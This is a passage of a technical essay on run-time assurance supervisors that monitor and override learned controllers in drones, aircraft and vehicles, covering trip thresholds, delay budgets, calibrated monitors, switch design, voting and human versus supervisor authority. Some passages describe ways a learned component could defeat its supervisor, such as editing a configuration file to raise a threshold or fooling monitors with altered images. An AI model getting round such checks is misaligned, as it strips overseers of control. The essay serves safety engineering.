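A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 125 m to stop from 100 mph (44.7 m/s). If it is travelling at that speed 50 m from a wall, it has broken no limit, but it will hit the wall at about 77 mph even if it brakes at once. Two feet from the wall, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is about 7 mph.

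The safe set depends on the fallback controller as well as the machine. If the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 250 m. If the fallback can also steer, it may save a car that braking alone could not. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. A simple fallback usually has a smaller safe set, so the supervisor has to trip earlier than it would with a perfect fallback. A supervisor that corrects or blends commands, instead of switching controllers, also needs a defined boundary for its safe set.

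### A threshold from first principles

Suppose one vehicle is closing on another that holds its speed, and the fallback controller brakes the closing vehicle. Let D be the minimum gap the vehicles must keep, V the closing speed, T the total delay before the brakes take full effect, and b the deceleration from braking.

1. During the delay the closing speed stays at V, so the gap shrinks by VT.
2. The brakes then reduce the closing speed from V to zero in V/b seconds. The average closing speed in that time is V/2, so the gap shrinks by a further V²/(2b).
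3. The gap that remains must be at least D.

The supervisor must therefore trip when the gap falls to

D + VT + V²/(2b).

With a minimum gap of 10 m, a closing speed of 20 m/s, a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the threshold is 10 + 10 + 50 = 70 m. With a delay of 1.5 s it is 10 + 30 + 50 = 90 m. If a designer kept the 70 m threshold but the real delay was 1.5 s, the vehicles would collide at about 9 m/s.

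The threshold responds very differently to different changes:

| Change from the first case | Threshold (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Delay of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 90 |
| Braking of 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 87 |
| Closing speed of 30 m/s instead of 20 m/s | 138 |
| Learned component accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 75 |

The last row matters because the learned component still has control for most of the delay, and nobody has verified that it will hold its speed. If it can accelerate at a, the threshold becomes

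D + VT + aT²/2 + (V + aT)²/(2b).

The designer should use the largest acceleration the machine can physically produce, or the largest that a verified limiter allows. The designer should be equally cautious in allowing for errors in the measured gap and speed, and for the other vehicle, which may brake. Train protection systems calculate in a similar way how early a train must brake for a lower speed limit.

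Published formulas need checking too. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, studies a drone that follows another, with a monitor that samples at least every τ seconds. The printed threshold simplifies to D + V²/(2b) − bτ²/2, where V is the maximum closing speed. This threshold shrinks as the interval between samples grows, but a slower monitor needs more room. With the figures above and τ = 0.5 s, the formula gives 59.5 m, which is 10.5 m too little. This may be only a misprint, but a supervisor that used the formula as printed would fail to trip in some cases where it should.

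Their second example has the right form. A drone meets an intruder head-on and moves sideways to let it pass. The threshold is

D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A)),

where V_max is the top speed of each aircraft and √(2D/A) is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D at an acceleration A. With D = 10 m, V_max = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the supervisor must trip at about 119 m. Braking would not help here, because the intruder would keep coming. A threshold is correct only for the fallback manoeuvre that the designer had in mind when calculating it.

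### The delay budget

The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divides the response time into three delays: input delay from the sensors and the input manager, decision delay from the monitor and the switch, and a further delay before the recovery function begins to manoeuvre the aircraft. The recovery time is the response time plus the time the manoeuvre takes. The threshold has to leave at least that long before the aircraft reaches its limit, and designers may add a safety buffer.

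The 2021 edition calls the limit a "predefined bound" and counts any violation of it as a failure of the run-time assurance system. Designers derive the threshold, which the edition calls the "trigger threshold", from that bound. Either can be fixed or can change during flight, as the 70 m threshold does when the closing speed changes.

An illustrative budget for the half-second delay might look like this:

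| Stage | What happens | Delay (ms) | Distance at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sensor measures, filters and sends a reading | 120 | 2.4 |
| Decision | Supervisor waits for its next cycle and runs the test | 100 | 2.0 |
| Switching | Switch connects the fallback controller | 30 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle response | Brakes build up to full force | 250 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 500 | 10.0 |

In this example, a faster processor would help little because half of the delay comes from the brakes. A filter that averages more readings removes noise and prevents nuisance trips, but it also delays every genuine trip. If a person has to notice an alarm and respond, that can add another second, which would raise the threshold from 70 m to 90 m.

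Every entry has to be a worst case, which can be far from the average. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, timed the decision step of a supervisor on a small delivery robot. It took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, almost 150 times as long. Both times are short compared with the robot's control cycle, but on a slower processor, a worst case that far above the average could use up the whole budget.

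### Calculating the safe set in advance

A single formula describes the safe set for one vehicle braking in a straight line. For an aircraft, attitude, turn rate, wind and fuel also matter, and usually no simple formula covers them all. Engineers can then either calculate the safe set before the machine operates or test each state as it arises.

To calculate it in advance, they often look for a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like energy and never rises while the fallback controller is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a mass whose position x₁ and speed x₂ must each stay between −1 and 1. The fallback gives the mass an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. Their function, written here as W, is

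W = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the fallback, W changes at a rate of −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive. So if W starts at or below 1, it stays there, and every state with W at or below 1 lies within the limits. The supervisor only has to calculate W for the next state and compare it with 1, which takes a few multiplications.

Such a set is usually too small. The states with W ≤ 1 make up about 69% of the constraint set, but calculating the paths directly shows that the fallback would succeed from about 94% of it. The supervisor would therefore trip unnecessarily in about 25% of the constraint set. The method also requires a great deal of computation as machines become more complicated. Just listing the states of a machine with ten variables, at 20 values each, takes about ten trillion entries.

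Jäger and colleagues reduce this waste by splitting the calculation. Their robot must stay within 1 m of its path, and how well its verified controller recovers depends on how sharply the path bends. For each range of curvature, a program divides the possible states into cells and bounds every route the robot could take from each cell. A cell counts as safe if all those routes stay within 1 m of the path and end in a small region where the controller is known to be stable. If a cell fails, the program splits it and tests the smaller cells, up to a fixed depth.

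In operation, the supervisor estimates the curvature ahead and accepts the learned controller's command only if the next state is safe for every curvature in that estimate. On a straight pavement it can ignore sharp bends, so the safe set is larger. The check is fast because the slow calculations are already finished. But the method covers only the curvatures the engineers analysed in advance, and a wrong estimate of the curvature could lead the supervisor to use the wrong set.

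### Simulating the fallback in flight

The alternative is to simulate the fallback controller from the present state. In every cycle the supervisor predicts the state that the learned component's command would lead to, simulates the fallback from there for T seconds, and accepts the command only if

φ(t) ∈ C_A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T) ∈ C_b.

Here φ(t) is the simulated state after t seconds of fallback control, C_A is the constraint set, and C_b is the backup set, a region inside C_A where the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely. Without the second condition, the supervisor could approve a path that is clear for ten seconds but hits a mountain a second later. Hobbs and colleagues suggest backup sets that are easy to find, such as a ground vehicle at rest, a fixed-wing aircraft circling in clear air, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

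Suppose the drone flies towards the fence at 10 m/s and its fallback slows it at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. At 15 m from the fence, one more 50 ms cycle under the network would bring it to 14.5 m, and the simulated stop would end 2 m short of the fence, so the supervisor accepts the command. Each further cycle uses another half metre. At 12.5 m from the fence, the next cycle would leave only 12 m, so the supervisor trips. This calculation assumes that switching to the fallback is instantaneous. If switching takes 0.3 s, the simulation must first carry the drone forward for that time, and the supervisor trips 3 m earlier.

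A single simulation takes little computation. Simulating ten seconds in steps of 50 ms takes 200 steps, or 4,000 steps a second if the supervisor repeats the simulation in every cycle. The supervisor can also easily update the simulation if the drone picks up a heavy parcel or an obstacle appears, whereas a precomputed set would have to be recalculated.

A single simulated path is only as accurate as its model, and small errors in wind or speed grow the further ahead it runs. The simulation can also miss an obstacle that lies between its points. At 10 m/s, points 0.1 s apart are a metre apart, so a cable could fit between them. Shorter time steps or a margin around each obstacle can close the gaps.

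A supervisor can allow for uncertainty by calculating bounds on all the paths the fallback might follow, but this takes far more computation. Jäger and colleagues explain that simple shapes such as boxes cannot fit the curved sets of possible states, so each step adds some excess, and the bounds grow until the supervisor trips too early. More exact shapes avoid some of this excess, but they usually take too long to calculate in flight, and it is hard to guarantee that they will be ready before the next cycle. If a result arrives late, the supervisor has no valid prediction and, under the drone's state table, would trip.

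Most designs that simulate the fallback combine both methods, since engineers have to know the backup set in advance. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation, which saves time and reduces the effect of errors in the model. Engineers can do nearly all the work beforehand for a machine with simple motion, but they have to leave more to simulation as the machine gets more complicated.

### Nuisance trips against missed trips

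Any margin that reduces missed trips will also cause some nuisance trips. The best margin depends on the loss from each. Suppose a trip always prevents the accident, and let c be the loss from a trip, in time or equipment, and m the loss from the accident. If p is the chance of an accident without a trip, the supervisor should trip when pm > c, or p > c/m. If m is a thousand times c, the threshold is a risk of 0.1%. For a machine that could kill, m/c should be much higher, and the threshold soon falls below any risk that engineers can estimate from data.

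Nuisance trips can cause accidents too, because people disconnect a supervisor that keeps interrupting them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study for the fighter-jet system Auto GCAS, in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their responses, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A lift door can be set to reopen more readily, because reopening for no reason does little harm.

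A better calculation can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* tested two trip conditions on a simulated drone. One was a hand-written distance threshold, and the other was a weighted sum of distances, speeds and wind speeds, with weights learned by a computer. A trip switched off the rotors and opened a parachute. Without a supervisor, random wind blew the drone out of its permitted area in about a quarter of flights. Across the settings tested, the weighted sum gave a better trade-off between how often the parachute opened and how often the drone left the area.

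The result is better evidence for measuring speed and wind than for learning the weights. A rule based on distance alone treats a drone moving along the fence the same as one flying straight at it, if both are equally far away. The study did not compare the learned weights with a stopping-distance formula, which also uses speed and can be checked by hand. The learned condition is at least a short weighted sum, chosen because a neural network would have been hard to verify.

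### Monitors calibrated on data

Sometimes engineers do not know the machine well enough to write a formula. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) studies a warning system for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The simulated pilot pushed the rudder fully one way for a second, then fully the other way for a second. A flight became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the system had to warn the pilot at least 0.25 s before that.

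The team simulated aircraft with randomly chosen properties until 50 flights had become unsafe. The monitor then worked in three steps:

1. A simple linear model used the last three readings, taken 0.05 s apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead.
2. The monitor compared that prediction with stored examples. Its score was the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score meant danger.
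3. The monitor gave a warning if the score was at or below a threshold.

The team sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the data. Suppose the team wants to miss at most 10% of unsafe flights. It then uses the 46th lowest of the 50 scores from the unsafe examples as the threshold. If a new unsafe flight comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8%. In general, for N unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.

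Feldman and colleagues repeated the process with ten sets of data and tested the monitors on 500 flights. The monitors' miss rate stayed below the permitted rate, and they gave fewer false warnings than most of the alternatives, but a hand-made rule did better. That rule used the same linear prediction and checked how close the predicted sideways acceleration was to the limit. When engineers can state the limit in terms of something they measure, a hand-made rule is probably better. The example-based method is meant for limits that are hard to write down or too slow to calculate in flight.

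The guarantee covers unsafe flights as a group, so it does not mean that a particular flight without a warning has a 90% chance of being safe. It does not limit false warnings. It also assumes that the real aircraft is like a random draw from the simulated ones, so the 10% figure no longer holds if the simulator is wrong in some important way. The quarter-second warning leaves little time, because a person takes roughly that long to react to a simple signal, and the aircraft then needs time to respond.

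The number of unsafe examples also limits the miss rate the method can guarantee. With 50 unsafe flights, it cannot guarantee a rate below 1/51, or about 2%, unless it warns on every flight. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take 999,999 unsafe flights. A simulator might produce that many, but its errors would then matter far more than the statistical limit.

Calibrated monitors can carry different guarantees. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a failure detector for robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It calibrates the detector on successful runs, which limits the rate of false alarms on new successful runs but guarantees nothing about missed failures. Successful runs are easier to collect, but for a lethal machine a guarantee about missed failures matters more.

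### What the supervisor can measure

All these methods depend on measurements. An altimeter and a satellite receiver can support limits on height and position without the learned component. A rule such as "do not hit a pedestrian" requires detecting pedestrians, and often nothing on board except the learned component can do that.

A supervisor that relies on the learned component's perception can fail because of that component's errors, even when the trip formula and the program that runs it are correct. With the same 70 m threshold, if a neural network measures the gap and overestimates it by 40 m, the supervisor trips when the real gap is only 30 m. The vehicles cover 10 m during the delay, brake over the remaining 20 m, and collide at about 15 m/s. If the network does not detect the other vehicle at all, the supervisor never trips.

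The input manager in ASTM's 2021 edition can catch some of these errors by checking that independent measurements agree with a known model of how the machine moves. If a camera system reports that an aircraft has jumped 30 m sideways in a tenth of a second, but the inertial sensors recorded no such movement, the input manager can reject the report. The check needs a second source, so Cofer's team built three other estimates of the runway centreline.

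Radar can provide a second source of data on obstacles, since it can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. But it may not distinguish a child from a large cardboard box. A supervisor that trips for both will cause nuisance trips, and one that ignores small objects will miss some people. Some hazards depend entirely on what an object is. A weapon that has mistaken a bus for a military truck may be flying with every physical reading inside its limits.

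### Monitoring the component itself

When no independent measurement exists, engineers can monitor the learned component for signs that it is likely to be wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort these monitors into three groups in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and build one of each for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing.

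- An operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is where the network is meant to work. Here the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of its centreline and within 10° of wings level, among other limits.
- An input monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. This one measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is). It rejected any image with an extreme value.
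- A model monitor checks what the network does with the image. This one recorded the values in the network's last internal layer when its training detections were correct, and rejected detections whose values fell outside that range. Others check the network's stated confidence, or whether the runway jumps about between images.

The groups cover different failures. To test the second and third monitors, the team added fog, blur, noise and other defects to 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the first monitor could not detect any of these defects. In principle it could also check the weather, but the data set contained no weather records.

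| What the supervisor monitors | Example of a trip condition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state of the machine | Simulated stop ends beyond the fence | A hazard that no independent sensor measures |
| Operating conditions | Aircraft is outside the approved approach | An error under approved conditions |
| Component's inputs | Image is darker than almost all training images | An error on an ordinary image |
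| Component's confidence | Confidence is below a set level | A confident error |
| Component's outputs | Runway jumps between two images | A steady error |

How unusual an input is only roughly predicts whether a network will make an error. As Dario and colleagues point out, a network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some that look like its training data. Networks are also often overconfident when they are wrong, which makes any rule based on confidence less reliable. An attacker can exploit both weaknesses with an image altered so slightly that a person would not notice.

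These monitors can also cause many nuisance trips. If each of the four image tests rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they may reject up to 4%. At ten images a second, that could mean a rejection every 2.5 seconds, so the supervisor would have to wait for several rejections in a row before tripping, and the delay budget would have to include that wait. Dario and colleagues propose measuring such drawbacks separately from the benefits, by counting how many dangerous images a monitor removes, how many it lets through, and how many good ones it wrongly rejects.

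Engineers can verify and certify the operating-conditions monitor in the usual way because it is a list of fixed limits. The other two monitors are harder to verify because they derive their limits from training data, which brings back part of the problem that the supervisor was supposed to avoid. A reviewer can easily inspect a range of brightness but learns little from a range of values inside a neural network.

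Monitoring the physical state has the advantage that the cause of the danger does not matter. The drone's supervisor trips when the drone can only just stop before the fence, whether because of a bad image, a software fault or a gust. Wherever an independent sensor can measure the hazard, that measurement should decide the trip. Monitors on the component can then add trips but should never be able to cancel one. If the learned component is the only source of information about a hazard, these monitors may reduce the risk, but they cannot give the supervisor a dependable trip condition. The designer then has to add a sensor or keep the machine away from places where the hazard can arise.

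## Where the supervisor's authority sits

Even a correct trip condition protects people only if the supervisor can act on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* separates what a learned controller can propose (its capability) from its authority to affect the machine. How firmly a machine enforces that separation depends on where the supervisor sits between the learned component and the motors.

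### From the network to the motors

On the fenced drone, the network receives a goal and sensor readings and calculates a command. The command travels to a switch, which connects either the network or the fallback controller to the motor controllers. These drive the motors with current from the battery, provided that they receive an enabling signal. A supervisor can act at four points on this path:

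| Point | What the supervisor does | What it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the network | Changes the goal or limits the options | Unsafe choices by a network that responds correctly | The network ignores the advice |
| Network's output | Passes, alters or blocks each command | Commands it can recognise as unsafe | No safe command exists, or the filter's model is wrong |
| Switch | Connects the fallback controller | Everything the network sends | The switch sticks |
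| Power or enabling signal | Turns the motors off | Commands from any controller | A contact welds shut, or the machine is dangerous without power |

A supervisor interferes least when it only advises the learned component. Hobbs and colleagues describe reference governors, which change the target a controller receives and leave its output alone. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that acts at the same point by giving a learning program a list of safe actions. Both depend on the learned component responding correctly, which a crashed network won't do. Advice can therefore make trips rarer, but the machine still needs a control further along the path.

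A supervisor can also make the network's task easier. On the taxiing aircraft that Cofer describes, the supervisor's order to slow down shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach a higher confidence level, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

Engineers can reverse the roles and make the learned component the adviser. In *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), a learned component for a fixed-wing drone adds a bounded correction to the command that the autopilot follows. Only the autopilot moves the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. An extreme output from the learned component cannot drive a control surface to its limit, but the autopilot will still follow a bad correction within the bounds.

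### Filtering and the governor pattern

A filter acts on each command after the network has chosen it. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues give, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. It chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_des‖², subject to BC(x, u) ≥ 0.

Here u_des is the learned component's command and x is the machine's state. BC is a barrier condition, a formula whose value is at least zero for commands that keep the machine in its safe set.

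Suppose a rule limits the drone's speed towards the fence to 0.5 m/s for each metre of distance. At 10 m from the fence, the network commands 8 m/s towards it and 3 m/s along it. The nearest permitted command is 5 m/s towards the fence and 3 m/s along it, so the filter changes only the speed towards the fence, whereas a switch would replace both speeds. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), this kind of filter also corrects the machine smoothly near the boundary, where a switch may flip back and forth.

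The filter works only if the drone can follow the corrected command. Under this rule, a drone approaching at 8 m/s has to start braking at 4 m/s², its maximum deceleration. At a higher speed it could not slow down fast enough. Sometimes no available command meets the barrier condition, and one algorithm from Hobbs and colleagues then sends the backup controller's command.

Filters also cannot enforce every kind of requirement. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a finite state machine to check whether a proposed command would produce a "bad prefix", meaning a history that already breaks the requirement whatever happens next. A drone that crosses a fence has produced a bad prefix for "never cross the fence", but no flight history is a bad prefix for "eventually return home", because a drone that is still out might yet return. Adding a deadline, such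 as returning within 20 minutes, makes a violation something the monitor can detect.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends a general version of this design, in which every machine learning component is paired with a "governor", named after the mechanical device, that keeps the component's output within a correct operating envelope. The learned component must have no direct link to the actuators. The governor must be able to stop a wrong output from reaching the rest of the system, so a monitor that only records errors would not qualify.

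The governor can check a sequence of outputs as well as single ones. In Luckcuck's example, a driverless car meets a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and its classifier keeps switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Either label alone might look acceptable. Under the governor's rule, the car slows down and prepares to stop if the classifier has not settled on one label within a set time.

Luckcuck cites software that drops any message violating a formal specification as one way to build a governor. Dropping a message is safe only if the receiver has a defined response to silence. Otherwise, the motors may keep following the previous command. Luckcuck also warns that with an ordinary software governor, engineers must verify the governor instead of the learned component, and although the governor is probably simpler, it presents similar problems. He therefore prefers a governor built from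 a formal specification that engineers can verify.

### Cutting the power

Switching to the fallback controller stops every output from the network, including those that a filter would wrongly accept. Cutting the motors' power also stops a faulty fallback controller or motor controller, but it cannot remove energy that the machine already has. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 10 m/s at a height of 50 m takes about 3.2 seconds to fall and travels 32 m horizontally in that time. If it must land inside the fence, the supervisor has to cut the power at least 32 m from it, whereas braking at 4 m/s² needs only 12.5 m.

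NASA's Safeguard system makes this kind of prediction. It continuously calculates where a small drone would come down after a total loss of power (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022, *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*). If the predicted path crosses the fence, Safeguard issues a warning. The user can adjust how early an ordinary warning comes, but a critical warning comes early enough that the drone will stay inside the fence if the flight ends at that point.

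In the design the NASA team tested, a separate program used these warnings to choose a response and then told the drone's commercial autopilot to change mode. This lets the drone hold its position or land gently. But the order goes through the same autopilot that the system is monitoring, so the response fails if the autopilot has frozen or ignores the order. A supervisor needs at least one way to act that does not depend on the part it supervises.

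### Veto and permission

A supervisor's signal can work in two opposite ways. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. With permission, nothing happens unless the supervisor keeps consenting. Both work equally well while everything is healthy, but they respond differently to faults. The table assumes that a voltage on a wire carries the objection or the consent:

| Fault | Veto | Permission |
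|---|---|---|
| Supervisor loses power | Machine continues unsupervised | Machine stops |
| Wire breaks | Machine continues unsupervised | Machine stops |
| Supervisor freezes during normal running | Machine continues unsupervised | Machine continues unsupervised if the voltage stays on |
| Wire touches the power supply | Machine stops | Machine continues unsupervised |

Permission handles the first two faults better, but permission sent as a steady voltage does not protect against the other two. Engineers can address both by sending it as a series of pulses, each valid for only 100 ms, for example. A frozen output or a wire stuck at the supply voltage produces no new pulses, so the permission runs out. The supervisor's program should generate each pulse only after completing a full check, because a separate timer could keep sending pulses after the program has failed.

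A veto's main drawback is that a fault can stay hidden. Suppose each machine's wire breaks once in a million hours on average, and technicians test it once a year. In a fleet of 1,000 machines running all the time, about nine wires break each year. With a veto, a broken wire goes unnoticed for six months on average, so at any moment about four machines are running without a working supervisor. With permission, a broken wire stops the machine, which reveals the fault but causes about nine unnecessary stops a year across the fleet.

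Requiring the supervisor's permission to operate suits machines that are safe when unpowered. A train can have brakes that engage when power is lost, and a weapon can have an arming interlock that keeps it inert until every condition is met. In both cases, the machine goes to its safe state if the supervisor fails.

An aircraft in flight is different because, if its motors needed a continuous signal from the supervisor to run, a broken wire would cause a crash. With one such fault every 100,000 flight hours, a fleet flying a million hours a year would lose ten aircraft a year.

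Designers can still use permission in an aircraft by requiring it only for the learned component, as on the fenced drone. When permission stops, the switch defaults to the fallback controller, which has its own power and needs no permission. A supervisor failure therefore causes a change of controller, but the safety of the flight then depends on the fallback.

A veto may be better when the primary controller is a trained pilot. The fighter-jet system Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem supporting it has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which might otherwise lead Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. When Auto GCAS does not act, a qualified pilot is still flying the jet, whereas a supervisor over a neural network that did not act would leave an unverified program in control.

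### What independence requires

A supervisor that shares parts with the learned component can fail at the same moment and for the same reason:

| Shared part | How one fault defeats both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | A frozen satellite receiver gives the network and the supervisor the same wrong position |
| Processor | The network's calculations use up the time that the supervisor needs for its cycle |
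| Power supply | A voltage dip restarts both computers |
| Memory | A stray write from the network's program changes the coordinates of the fence |
| Development team | Engineers misread a height in feet as metres and build the same mistake into both |

Safeguard avoids several of these problems by running on hardware isolated from the autopilot. Ancel and colleagues also require the monitor to be simpler than the autopilot and less likely to fail. Separate hardware alone does not meet this requirement, because it can run software as complicated as the autopilot's.

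Shared sensors are harder to avoid on a small machine. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) simulates several supervisors for a neural network that flies a drone. One represents a simple on-board system and uses the same observations as the network. Another represents a ground-based system and knows the true positions and motion of the drone and other aircraft. If another aircraft is missing from the observations, neither the network nor the on-board supervisor can avoid it. The ground-based supervisor could, but a real one would depend on a radio link.

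Information can also pass between monitors that have separate sensors. On Cofer's taxiing aircraft, the vision estimate resets the GPS position, and the best estimate from GPS or vision sets the inertial monitor's starting point. This limits drift, but an error in the vision estimate during a reset could spread to the other two.

The supervisor's settings need the same protection as its program. The NASA team's risk-assessment software, a companion to Safeguard, reads its thresholds from a mission configuration file at the time of flight. This makes the software easy to adapt to another mission, but any program that can write to the file can raise a threshold until the supervisor never trips. A network that only outputs motor commands cannot do this, but some learned components can also run programs or edit files on the aircraft's computer. The settings should therefore sit in memory that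 such a component physically cannot write to. Technicians can then change them on the ground, with a key and a second person's check.

A physical barrier offers still more independence. Luckcuck describes a robot arm surrounded by a physical wall, with a software limit that stops the arm before it reaches the wall, and calls the software the penultimate line of defence. Engineers can set the software limit slightly inside the wall to give the arm room to slow down. The wall needs no sensors, power or settings, but engineers can't build one around an aircraft.

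### The switch as a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone defeats the design. The switch is a single point of failure because every command passes through it, including those from the fallback controller. If it sticks in the network's position, no trip can take effect. If it sticks between positions, the motors receive no commands even if both controllers work.

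A spring that returns the switch to the fallback position helps if the switch loses power, but not if a contact welds shut. Technicians can test the switch in both directions before each flight. Designers can add a second way to stop the network's commands, such as cutting power to its computer, although the motor controllers must then respond safely when the commands stop. On a drone with eight motors, they can also give each motor its own switch. If one switch sticks, the fallback controller still commands the other seven motors and can probably keep the drone under control.

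Adding more supervisors, each with its own monitor and fallback, makes a system harder to verify. A poster by Barron Associates, an aerospace research firm, describes drones with uncertified functions at every level from mission planning to attitude control, each protected by a certified monitor and fallback. The poster calls this "a highly complex RTA design" because the protected systems interact. When one level switches to its fallback, the inputs to the others change, so engineers have to verify the combination as well as each part.

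### The arithmetic of voting

Several supervisors can also vote on whether to trip. A channel is a complete supervisor with its own sensors and processor. Suppose each channel fails to trip with probability p = 0.001 when there is danger, and trips with the same probability on a safe flight.

- With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the machine. It misses only if both channels miss, which has probability p² = 10^-6. It trips falsely if either channel does, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or about 0.002.
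- With two-out-of-two voting, both channels must agree to trip, so the two figures change places.
- With two-out-of-three voting, any two channels can trip the machine. It misses if two or three channels miss, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 × 10^-6. The same formula gives the probability of a false trip.

| Arrangement | Missed trips per million dangerous situations | False trips per million safe flights |
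|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 1 | 1,999 |
| Two-out-of-two | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 | 3 |

One-out-of-two voting suits a machine that can stop without much harm or disruption. Two-out-of-three voting needs an extra channel but makes both missed trips and false trips rare, so it is better where a false trip is also dangerous, as in an aircraft.

These figures assume that the channels fail independently, and shared causes can easily make the real figures much worse. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, reports that the main shared cause of concern in nuclear plants is software faults common to every identical copy. If a program contains a mistake, all three copies contain it, so a vote among them will not catch it. The established defence is to use channels that differ in design, which is called design diversity.

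A hidden fault also changes how many of the working channels must vote to trip the machine. If one of three channels can no longer trip, both of the others must, and the chance of a missed trip rises from about 3 × 10^-6 to 0.002, which is higher than for a single healthy channel. If the faulty channel is permanently tripped, either of the others can trip the machine alone, so false trips become more common than missed ones. Each channel therefore needs regular tests, and operators need to know when one has failed.

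The part that counts the votes can be a single point of failure. If it fails in ten trips per million, it causes more missed trips than the three channels together. Engineers can avoid a separate counter by wiring the channels' relay contacts into the power line as three parallel branches, each with contacts from two channels in series: A and B, B and C, and A and C. Current flows only while at least two channels have not tripped. If A's contact in the first branch welds shut, the machine still stops when all three channels trip, and it fails to stop only when A and C trip but B does not.

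### When one bad unit out of three prevails

A 2008 accident shows that having three units does not guarantee a sound vote. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 ft. One of its three air data units began sending false spikes in many measurements. Two minutes later, spikes in the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) led the flight computers to pitch the aircraft down.

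According to an earlier ATSB report, the other two units were still working correctly. The aircraft also had three flight computers, but Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that all three received the same bad data from the units. The ATSB traced the problem to the algorithm that processed the angle of attack. In a very specific situation, several spikes from one unit could produce a nose-down command. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, the investigators knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. A practical test programme would be unlikely to find a fault that rare. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

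### Human, supervisor and learned component

The learned component should rank last. It should not be able to override the human or the supervisor, delay a trip, or reconnect itself afterwards. It is harder to decide whether the human or the supervisor should rank first.

When a machine has a safe state, it often doesn't matter whether the human or the supervisor has priority. Either can stop a train, for example, and both must agree before it moves again. Priority matters when they command incompatible actions, such as when a pilot pushes an aircraft's nose down and the supervisor pulls it up.

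The argument for ranking the supervisor above the human is that a human can be incapacitated or react too slowly. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered a recovery three times by radio. As he made the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 ft above the ground. At the average rate of that dive, the jet would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds.

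The argument against giving the supervisor final authority is that its sensors may be faulty or it may face a situation its designers did not foresee. On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers misread a situation that the pilots understood correctly, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The evidence on whether the captain could have prevented the accident is weaker, but a contributor to a pilots' forum (2011) read the official report as showing that he could not counter the computers' command by pulling back on the stick. The computers ran conventional software with authority to protect the aircraft, and a supervisor over a neural network could fail in the same way.

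The rarer real danger is, the larger the share of the supervisor's overrides that are unjustified. Suppose that a human fails to respond to a real danger on one flight in 100,000, and that the supervisor trips falsely on one flight in 1,000. In a million flights there are about 10 justified overrides and 1,000 unjustified ones, so 99% are unjustified. With the two-out-of-three vote, unjustified overrides fall to about 3, and about three-quarters of overrides are justified. A supervisor should therefore not outrank a competent human until its false trips are very rare or do little harm.

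Designers can also limit the override itself:

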